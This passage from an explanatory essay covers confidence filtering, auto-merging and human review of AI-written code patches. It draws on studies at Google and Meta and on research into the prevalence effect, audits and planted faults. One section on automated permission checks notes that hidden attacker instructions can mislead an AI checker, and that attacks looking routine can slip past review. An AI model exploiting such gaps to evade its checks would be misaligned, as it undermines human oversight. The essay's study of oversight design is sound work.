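The second filter, called validation, checks the finished patch. It runs tests, and then a model reads the bug report and the original files and describes what a correct fix should do. In a separate call, the model compares the patch with this description and decides whether the bug is fixed. If the answer is yes, the confidence score comes from the probabilities of the words in that answer, and the team can choose to show only the highest-scoring patches.

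The researchers tried this on 174 bugs that people had reported and Google had already fixed. They counted a patch as successful if it passed a test the tool had not seen.

| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate of the patches shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention and a yes from validation | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention and a validation score in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
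| Abstention and a validation score in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

With one patch per bug, a reviewer would read 174 unfiltered patches to get about 20 good ones. The strictest filters would leave 12 patches to read, about six of them good.

Filtering removed most of the good patches. The tool could fix 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published percentages imply that abstention skipped about 30 of these. Given one successful patch for a bug, validation alone would have shown it 54% of the time with the yes-or-no verdict and only 16% of the time with the top-tenth cutoff. These were old bugs, so losing the fixes did Google no harm, but in everyday use a developer would have to write each missing fix by hand.

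That may be reasonable when nine in ten patches are bad, since reviewers would otherwise spend most of their time on failures and might stop reading the tool's patches. It is harder to justify for a tool whose patches are mostly good. Even at Google, filtering was not always the best use of the score. For 50 bugs that came with a test reproducing the fault, half of the patches that passed this test were acceptable, and the strictest validation raised that share to 62%. But a reviewer given four unfiltered patches that passed the test had a 74% chance of getting at least one acceptable fix.

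Cambronero and colleagues also describe a bad patch that passed the strictest validation. According to the bug report, the number format needed to change in one situation, but the patch changed it everywhere. The model's description of a correct fix also omitted this distinction. Bad patches that remain after filtering may therefore be unusually convincing.

### Merging without a reader at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that merges some changes with no human review. A change written by Meta's AI coding agent has to pass several checks:

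1. The type of task, such as removing unused code, must have a clean 60-day record, with no production incidents, few reverts (merged changes that someone later undid) and few rejections by people.
2. The change must not touch certain areas, including open-source code and code that falls under financial reporting rules.
3. A model that predicts production incidents must place the change among the safest 50%, or the safest 20% if Meta has not specifically approved that type of task.
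4. An AI reviewer must classify every edit as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

The change then waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. For some changes written by people, Meta instead lets the author merge first and get a human review afterwards.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. Incidents would then be 13.5 times as common among the flagged changes as among the rest, even if human review never prevented any.

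Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Meta also relaxed the risk cutoff from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety. But they don't give separate incident rates for before and after, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. A fairer test would send a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

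### Automated checks for routine actions

An automated check can also handle coding agents' routine requests for permission to run commands. In Anthropic's experiment, such a check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions as they came up. They recommend combining automated filtering with human judgment on selected cases. Their main worry about relying on an AI check alone is that an attacker's hidden instructions could mislead the checker the same way they mislead the agent. The checker also has no access to what the user wanted but never wrote down. Both are good reasons to keep a person involved, but if the check refers only requests that look suspicious, the person will never see an attack that looks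 routine.

### When bad patches become rare

Suppose a team withholds Tool B's low-scored patches, which removes 84 of the 100 bad ones. The share of bad patches among those the reviewer sees falls from one in ten to one in fifty. The reviewer can't use the score to find the remaining bad patches, because every patch shown has the same score of 98%.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes an experiment in which untrained people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

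Experts show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the cases in that work did. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in normal work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be chance. The session was also obviously a study, so rarity was not the only difference. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been at least as motivated when they thought the patients were real.

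*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average shift.

At an approval gate, this shift would make reviewers more willing to approve, which may be the right response. Suppose a reviewer who stopped 60% of bad patches and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones now stops 40% and wrongly rejects just under 4%, with no change in their ability to tell bad patches from good ones. Among Tool B's 800 high-scored patches, about ten bad ones get through instead of six, but the reviewer rejects only 29 good ones instead of 78. If an approved bad patch counts as 9 units of harm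 and a rejected good one as 1, total harm falls from 136 to 115. If an approved bad patch counts as 99, total harm rises from 712 to 979. The shift is therefore dangerous mainly where a bad patch does great harm.

### How far this applies to code

Researchers do not seem to have tested the prevalence effect in code review, but some of its likely causes could also affect code reviewers. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner. A code reviewer could similarly open fewer files. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when they rarely find anything, which could happen in any repetitive task.

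The effect may be smaller in code review. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined compare a target rate of around 50% with one of 2% to 5%, and the shifts were smaller where the gap was smaller. The gap between 10% and 2% is much smaller. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no prevalence effect in a fairly easy medical task. Reviewers also find minor problems in many good patches, which might keep them alert. Recognizing a fault in code takes reasoning that spotting a tool in a picture does not. Reviewers will probably miss more faults as faults become rarer, but the 7% and 30% in the baggage experiment are a poor guide to how many more.

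Adding reviewers may not solve this, because they may all share the same expectation. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven people missed even more. A team with several reviewers should therefore let a single objection stop a patch, even though this will wrongly reject more patches.

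### Auditing patches at random

A team that reviews only low-scored patches learns how many of those scored 58% were bad, but it can't check whether a score of 98% is accurate. If the team instead withholds low-scored patches, it doesn't find out how many of them were good. Reviewing a random sample of both groups provides the missing data.

Suppose the team applies Tool B's 800 high-scored patches automatically and audits 40 of them. If two are bad, the best estimate for the whole group is 40 bad patches, well above the 16 that a score of 98% implies. But the sample is small, and the true share of bad patches could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%, so the team should audit more before changing anything.

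*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports reviewing unflagged cases too. It simulated payment reviews in SNAP, the main US food aid program. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if people reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 25 if they also did ordinary reviews of other cases. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the reason for it also applies to code: ordinary review can find errors the AI missed.

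The objection to audits is that they take a lot of work and mostly find nothing. If an audit of 100 patches finds no bad ones, the true rate of bad patches could still be as high as 3%, and it takes about 300 clean patches to lower that limit to 1%. Auditors also need to catch more than an ordinary review would, because if they catch only 60% of bad patches, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.2%. An audit should therefore include stronger tests or a specialist, which adds to the work.

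### Planting faults

A team can measure its catch rate by adding known bad patches to the review queue, recording what reviewers do, and blocking them from being merged. Airports use a similar method, threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Planting errors can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in approval records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and others in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. As with audits, small samples give imprecise estimates. If reviewers stop 12 of 20 planted patches, their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

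Planted targets may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding displays with planted Ts and giving feedback after them helped students find more of the real Ts without increasing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms.

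When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for both Ts and Os but planted only one of the letters, people got no better at finding the other. Planting patches with missing input checks might therefore not help reviewers notice a forgotten change to `urlize()`. Planting cases is also not clearly better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

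Keeping reviewers alert would also take many planted faults. The team would have to add 71 to Tool B's 800 patches to bring the share of bad ones back to one in ten. If that raised the catch rate from 40% to 60%, reviewers would stop about three more real bad patches. The effort might be worthwhile for login code but hardly for help pages. Planting a few faults to measure the catch rate is easier to justify, provided reviewers have agreed to the practice, as the radiologists did.

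### Telling reviewers about reverts

Reviewers could also learn from what happens to the patches they approve. If someone later reverts a patch, the team can show the reviewer what went wrong. Reverts are an incomplete record of faults, however, because some faults go unnoticed and developers fix others without reverting the patch. Adams and colleagues also note that some reverts are only precautionary.

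Telling reviewers after every patch whether they were right could make them less careful. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "absent" when people got this feedback after each item. They suggest that when targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Only one publication tested summaries after a block of items, so it is unclear whether a monthly report would avoid the problem.

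Epping and colleagues tested a different kind of feedback with 290 people who labeled images of blood cells on a crowdsourcing platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabeled images. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and gave people immediate feedback on those. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabeled images but raised more false alarms. A software team could try the same with an equal mix of good and bad past patches. As with the other remedies, the team would have to check whether its reviewers had become better at telling good patches from bad ones or only more suspicious.

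### Reviewing by potential harm

Confidence alone is a poor basis for choosing which patches a person reviews, because it leaves out how much damage a bad patch could do. If a bad login patch would do 99 units of damage, merging one that scores 98% without review has an expected damage of 1.98 units. A bad help page patch would do only 1 unit, so merging one that scores 58% has an expected damage of 0.42 units. A team that goes by confidence will merge the login patch unread and have someone review the help page patch. Meta's system partly avoids this by excluding sensitive areas and by using a model that predicts incidents instead of correctness.

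The weakness of this approach is that someone has to judge the harm in advance. A list of sensitive files is simple to apply but misses indirect effects, such as how `escape()` affects `urlize()`. A model trained on past incidents may miss new kinds of failure. Teams may also add to the list after each incident until reviewers again have more patches than they can read.

Even with a good list, bad patches may be rare among the ones that reach a person. If a reviewer reads only login patches that score 98%, one in fifty will be bad. Planted faults and a second reader are most likely to be worth the effort in reviews like this.
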